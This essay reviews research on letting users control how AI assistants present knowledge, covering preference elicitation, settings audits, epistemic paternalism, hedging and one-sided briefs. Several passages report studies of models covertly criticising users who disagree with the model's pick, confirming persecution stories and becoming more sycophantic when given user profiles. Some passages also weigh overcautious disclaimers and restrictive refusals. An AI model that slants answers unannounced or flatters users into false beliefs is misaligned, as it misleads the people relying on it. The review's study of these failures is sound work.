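An assistant can also find out what someone wants by asking. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method of choosing the most informative question reduces the number of questions, but the system still has to decide whether to ask. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time it would waste, exceeds the time needed to answer. If a wrong guess would waste five minutes of the analyst's time and answering a question takes ten seconds, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 3 percent. Saving the reply in a field means the analyst has to give it only once.

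An AI can also suggest questions for the user to ask. *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that follows each answer with four questions the learner could ask next, based on Aristotle's four causes: what a thing is made of, what form it takes, what brings it about and what it is for. In a study of 36 people, the tutor led to more engaging conversations and wider exploration than a baseline system. This approach could suggest "Which studies disagree?" to an analyst who hadn't thought to ask, but it wouldn't show how the analyst wants disagreements presented.

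Learning from behaviour requires less effort from users, but the system can draw the wrong conclusion. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a model can infer about them from their ChatGPT histories and which messages led to each inference. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences and judged 77.2 percent of them accurate. On average they were comfortable with the inferences and more curious than distressed, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

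Some of the mistakes would matter for epistemic preferences too. In one case, the system treated a single request as a lasting habit. In another, a participant pasted in a job description, and the system took its details as facts about that participant. An assistant could misread the medical researcher's one request on a relative's behalf in the same way. Even accurate inferences could be unwelcome. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate ones were not worth the system having.

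The study concerned personal information, and half of the inferences came from a selection that favoured sensitive ones, so its percentages don't apply to preferences about knowledge. Its design can still be used for them. A settings page could display "You seem to prefer peer-reviewed sources, based on these three conversations," and let the researcher accept, correct or delete the suggestion. Clark and colleagues also proposed a system that would suggest changes for the user to approve.

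### Audits built into the product

Users still need to know whether the assistant follows the settings they choose. In their paper on Offscript, Clark and colleagues urge companies to report how well custom instructions work and to build auditing tools into their products. Offscript requires users to run scripts, but a company could offer a "test my settings" button and, with the user's permission, base the test questions on past conversations. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the auditor could ask the user which topics to focus on.

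An audit can find a common failure quickly. If an assistant breaks a rule in 10 percent of answers, 20 test answers will contain at least one violation about 88 percent of the time. But 20 clean answers are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent, so the button shouldn't show a green tick meaning "always works".

The check also has to identify violations, and Offscript's two annotators often disagreed about what counted as one. Structured fields would make some violations easier to identify, because a program can check whether each claim has two links and whether each source is the right type of document. Judging balance would require human reviewers or an AI judge, and the audit should report how often they disagree.

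### Sliders or plain language?

The strongest case for plain language is that no menu can anticipate everything people want. The analyst can write "Treat studies of cities with vacancy decontrol separately," an option no company is likely to put in a menu. (Vacancy decontrol lets landlords reset the rent when a tenant leaves.) A capable model may understand that sentence, ask a clarifying question if it doesn't, and adjust when the analyst complains. On this view, menus are a temporary aid for weak models.

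Better models weaken the case for some controls. If a model reliably understands "about half as long", a length slider saves little effort. But even when the model understands a request, its search tool can still return press releases unless a filter excludes them. Controls also show the analyst which options exist, and the DimSteer participants valued changes they wouldn't have thought to request. And a field records which reading of "balanced" the analyst chose, so a colleague or an auditor can compare the answer with it.

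The two can work together, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' system. The analyst could write a sentence in ordinary language, the model could turn it into the five fields, and the analyst could correct any wrong field before the search began. Anything that didn't fit a field could stay as text, labeled as something the system can only request.

The number of settings still has to stay small. Five fields with four options each allow 1,024 combinations. Testing each one with 680 answers, the sample size suggested for ChatGPT's tone menus, would take about 700,000 answers. For users, settings that are sensible separately can also be too strict together. Suppose half of the claims in a draft have two suitable sources and 60 percent pass the confidence threshold. If the two properties are independent, only 30 percent of the claims would be kept.

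Few people would work that out in advance, and Clark and colleagues wanted the interface to explain this kind of trade-off. A preview could do so using one of the user's own briefings: "With these settings, your last briefing would have kept 6 of its 20 claims." The analyst could then accept one source per claim, lower the threshold, or decide that six well-supported claims are enough for the council.

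## Should an AI always present knowledge the way its user wants?

Better controls would help the patient ask for a confidence figure, but they would also let the patient switch off every expression of doubt. Whether an assistant should comply is partly an ethical question about how much say people should have over how they learn, and when others may overrule them.

### The case for doing what the user asks

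People differ in what they count as good evidence and in why they look things up. An assistant that overrides their choices usually knows less than they do about why they are asking.

In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) imagines a well-read library visitor who hides an unreliable history of the Vietnam War from a beginner. This may not help the beginner, whose interests may shift towards a side topic for which the book is a good introduction. The visitor could find this out by asking. Simpson assumes that a true belief benefits people only if it bears on something that interests them. If so, it is hard to help someone learn without consulting them.

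People also have to live with the consequences of their own decisions. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes this reason in its principle of non-paternalistic help, which says a model should point out risks the user may have overlooked and then respect the user's choice. Overriding people also has a practical drawback. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive responses lead people to disengage or look for a way around the restrictions, so a patient who finds one assistant evasive may switch to a less careful one.

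An assistant that overrides its user may not be neutral either. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The researchers first forced each model to pick a side. In new conversations, a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies when the user leaned against the model's pick, and in 16 percent when the user agreed with it. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own.

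A forced choice can make a weak leaning look like an opinion. On policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position 4 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Muse Glimmer 30B. But the gap between 46 and 16 percent is hard to explain if the models were only adding what the user had missed. An analyst who lets a model decide how to balance an answer may get the model's slant without knowing it.

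### The case for limits

People sometimes approve of answers that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a high potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

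In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who press a feedback button may not be typical users, and the researchers mostly measured potential for harm, not harm itself. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat approval as proof that an answer served its user well.

The evidence does not show that most people want flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 28.4 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8 percent and equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values,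 the preferred response was more agreeable in 15.8 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3 percent.

The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. People's preferences therefore seem to depend on who they are and how researchers ask them. A user who picks the more agreeable answer hasn't necessarily decided to give up accuracy.

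### Epistemic paternalism

In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson suggests defining epistemic paternalism as intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Withholding evidence is the standard example. Jackson also includes giving people information they don't want, influencing how they weigh evidence, and controlling the order in which they receive it. An assistant that kept adding warnings after the patient had told it to stop could therefore count as epistemic paternalism.

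Alvin Goldman introduced and defended epistemic paternalism in 1991. Courts, for example, often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors who know about them are more likely to misjudge the case. According to *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020), Goldman was responding to Thomas Scanlon, who doubted such protection because he valued autonomy. Goldman accepted that the legitimacy of this protection depends on the power of whoever controls the information, how far that control extends, and citizens' rights. These qualifications count against broad interference by AI companies, because a company's defaults can affect millions of people on every subject, whereas a judge controls the evidence in one trial under public rules.

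Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends interference on the grounds that people are overconfident. They can see why others need help with their reasoning, but they overestimate their own and so don't seek help. The patient who bans hedging may be an example. As Jackson and Bernal and Axtell describe the theory, it sets two conditions for justified interference: whoever interferes has the burden of proof, and the epistemic reasons must align with the other reasons, such as moral or medical ones.

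A short warning that one ferritin value can't establish a cause would probably meet both conditions, since it is well supported and medically useful. But the argument from overconfidence applies to the assistant too. A model that overestimates its own accuracy is poorly suited to correcting a patient's overconfidence, so its developer would need results from testing the model to meet the burden of proof.

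In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why improving someone's beliefs is valuable and finds a problem with each of two answers. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. It would then sometimes justify making beliefs worse, as when a doctor gives a placebo. An assistant that followed this reasoning might tell an anxious patient that the cause of their symptoms is certainly harmless. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, Bullock thinks it implausible that interference is ever justified. Many patients prefer not to know some things about their health, and increasing their knowledge is a weak reason to tell them anyway.

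A rule about what the assistant may assert largely avoids this dilemma. A doctor who won't call a diagnosis certain when it is 80 percent likely is refusing to say something false, not managing the patient's beliefs. The patient can still ask someone else or stop listening.

### Quick answers and long-term understanding

One person's wishes can also conflict. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to satisfy their curiosity quickly but would also benefit from a deeper understanding. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, suggest that AI could support people's reasoning without replacing it, such as by asking a user with a page of notes what they think of the structure before offering to write the essay. The researchers acknowledge that users may find extra context unhelpful or pedantic.

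The example doesn't show that understanding should always take priority. Simpson points out that people have limited time and brainpower, so learning more about one thing means neglecting another. The analyst may need to understand rent control but want only a quick answer about formatting a spreadsheet. An assistant can offer a fuller explanation, but it has little basis for imposing one.

Marchal and colleagues find the same difficulty in society as a whole. Groups disagree about free speech, and standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures, so an AI has no single set of epistemic goals to serve. One goal they consider is a shared body of verifiable knowledge, which democracies need. Another is fairer representation of different ways of knowing, including Indigenous knowledge. These goals can conflict when a community's account of its history lacks records that a fact-checker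 would accept.

Marchal and colleagues propose a compromise with two layers. Every system would have a fixed baseline, such as refusing to incite violence or create a clear and immediate risk to public health. Beyond that, the system would add society's concerns as context by default but leave control to the user. Someone curious about the Flat Earth theory could get a full, non-judgmental account of its logic and supporters, along with the evidence or lack of it. They recognise that even this account might lend the theory some legitimacy.

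#### Can accurate answers weaken people's judgment?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) argues that even reliable answers can do damage. It distinguishes reflective justification, where a person understands the reasons for a belief, from reliabilist justification, where the belief comes from a source that is usually right. Hila thinks language models can pass on reliable information but don't grasp the reasons behind it, and that people who come to depend on these models have less incentive to understand those reasons themselves. Their beliefs could be just as accurate but less well justified, and they would be worse at their professional and civic duties.

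If Hila is right, the patient's request for "just the answer" has a downside even when the answer is correct. Hila proposes guidelines for individuals, standards for institutions and possibly legal constraints.

The best reply is that people have always relied on sources they can't fully check, which frees them to think about other things. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing control of their life. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. A reliabilist would add that a belief from a dependable source is already justified.

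This reply succeeds against the claim that everyone must understand the basis of everything they believe. Hila's standard is less demanding. It allows people to rely on a source without knowing the underlying reasons if they consistently evaluate its reliability. That skill is harder to give up safely, because a driver soon notices when GPS leads to the wrong street, but a patient may never discover that a medical explanation was wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) counts a source as an authority for someone only if they truly believe it can help them and it really is in a much better position to know.

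*Epistemic Deference to AI* therefore defines authority as depending on both the source and the person, so an assistant could be an authority on ferritin for the patient but not for a specialist. The patient still needs a way to tell whether the assistant is an authority for them, and asking for "just the answer" removes most of the clues.

### Does personalization make assistants too agreeable?

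The information an assistant uses to personalize its answers can also make it more sycophantic. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five datasets. They included a randomly chosen profile in some prompts, with details such as age, education and personality. A judging model then compared replies written with and without the profile. In the table, 50 percent would mean the profile made no difference.

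| Setting | Property | Personalized reply showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

Profiles generally made the models more sympathetic, but their effect on the models' independence depended on the role. With profiles, the models more often questioned how users described their problems when acting as advisers, but conceded more when acting as debating partners. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy.

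A model that questions users more doesn't necessarily give better advice. Because the profiles were random, a model could have challenged someone's account of a problem by citing an unrelated trait. Kelley and Riedl also use "epistemic alignment" to mean how far a model adopts the user's beliefs, so more alignment in this sense can be a fault. They group hedging with tone as a form of deference, but "probably" in a medical answer is part of the claim.

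In ten-round debates between two copies of the same model, giving the defending copy its opponent's profile did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position. The defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. Some of those changes of position may have been reasonable, since experience can be evidence. The users and opponents were all simulated, so the study doesn't show how real conversations would go.

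Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often models agreed with users when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. They had written the test messages to invite agreement, so the increase could be smaller in ordinary use. The result is compatible with the advice findings, because a model can question how someone frames a problem and still endorse a false claim within it.

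Both studies support keeping preferences about presentation separate from personal details. In a follow-up test of one model, Kelley and Riedl found that demographic details alone made it more open to a user who disagreed with it, while neutral text unrelated to the user had no effect. The analyst can ask the model for two sources per claim without revealing their age, job or politics.

### A middle position

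One compromise is to let users choose the format, depth and confidence threshold, but require the assistant to be accurate and honest about its confidence. It could leave out a claim on request, but it could not state something it had good evidence against or make a claim sound more certain than the evidence allowed. This is stricter than OpenAI's published rules, which let users explicitly override the default against misleading them.

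#### "Never hedge"

An AI can drop some hedges, such as a stock disclaimer in every paragraph. *SIGMA* has a principle against hedging that serves the model's "own comfort more than the user's interests", and such a disclaimer fits that description. It is harder to decide whether to drop hedges that show the patient how likely a claim is.

Suppose a draft answer contains four claims that are 98 percent likely to be true, three that are 80 percent likely and three that are 60 percent likely. Stating all ten without qualification would produce about 1.9 false statements on average. With a threshold of 95 percent, the assistant would state only the first four, with an average of about 0.1 false statements. It could also rewrite the uncertain claims to describe the evidence directly, so that they need no qualification. For example, instead of telling a patient "Inflammation is the cause," it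 could say "Inflammation often raises ferritin, and a transferrin saturation test can help identify an iron disorder."

The distinction is less clear if the patient says, "I know you might be wrong. Just give me your best guess." The reply "Inflammation" is then honest, because the patient understands that it is a guess. The same reply would mislead if the patient had asked, "What is the cause?" A standing instruction to guess is riskier than a single request, since the patient may have forgotten it by the next blood test.

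#### "Give only the case for my side"

Arguing one side is a normal task. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models for the strongest argument for a given side, all six argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own pick. The middle position allows this because the user has chosen what the answer covers.

Even a one-sided brief must describe the evidence accurately. In the earlier example of a rent control briefing, seven of eight studies reported a smaller housing supply and one reported no change. An AI writing a brief for the tenants' side may cite only that one study and write, "A study found no change in supply." It may not write, "Research shows no change in supply," because that misstates the evidence as a whole.

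A brief can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a council member who hasn't seen the analyst's instruction. A heading such as "The case for rent control" solves most of this problem without adding the other side's arguments. If the analyst is using the brief to decide what to recommend, the assistant should respond differently, for example by offering the opposing evidence once and leaving it out if the analyst declines.

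#### "Use only sources from my tradition"

This request is easiest to grant when the question is about the tradition itself. Someone who asks what Catholic theology teaches about end-of-life care needs Catholic sources, not clinical trials. Questions of value can be similar. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims grounded in faith or moral frameworks separately, because empirical verification is the wrong test for them.

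Claims about the physical world, however, need evidence even when the user restricts the sources. Suppose the patient asks whether a herbal preparation lowers ferritin and wants only sources from a traditional system of medicine. The assistant can accurately write, "These texts recommend it for this purpose," but not "It lowers ferritin," unless there is evidence that it does. If research outside the tradition has found that the preparation damages the liver, the assistant should mention this even though the patient excluded such sources. The warning is mildly paternalistic, but it meets Ahlstrom-Vij's requirement that the epistemic and medical reasons support the same action.

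The harder objection is that accuracy is always judged by somebody's standard, and the middle position fixes that standard in advance. Traditional healers may know true things that nobody has tested in a trial. An assistant can allow for this by distinguishing "no trial has tested this" from "trials found no effect". But it can't satisfy a user who rejects trials altogether and wants the tradition's claims stated as fact.

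### Where presentation affects what people believe

Presentation is easiest to separate from truth in individual statements. Each claim in an answer can be true and suitably qualified whether the answer uses bullets or paragraphs, cites two papers or five, or stops after 100 words. It is harder to separate them in the answer as a whole, because people draw conclusions from what comes first and what is missing.

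Jackson cites experiments in which the order of evidence affected people's conclusions, and a 2014 study that argues patients decide better when the most important information comes first. Every answer has to put something first, so an assistant can't avoid this influence by doing what the user wants. In Bernal and Axtell's collection, the philosopher Fabien Medvecky argues that interfering with what others know is an ordinary and necessary part of communication. That seems right about selecting and ordering information, but it doesn't justify hiding those choices.

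A useful test is whether someone who saw both the instruction and the answer would form a false belief. A best guess passes if the reader can see that the user asked for one, and so does a one-sided brief. Ten unhedged claims written under a "never hedge" instruction do worse, because even a reader who knows about the instruction can't tell which claims the assistant is 98 percent sure of and which it is only 60 percent sure of. An assistant should therefore display any standing instruction that has narrowed an answer. A line such as "Opposing arguments omitted at your request" would remind the analyst of the setting and warn the council member who reads the copy.
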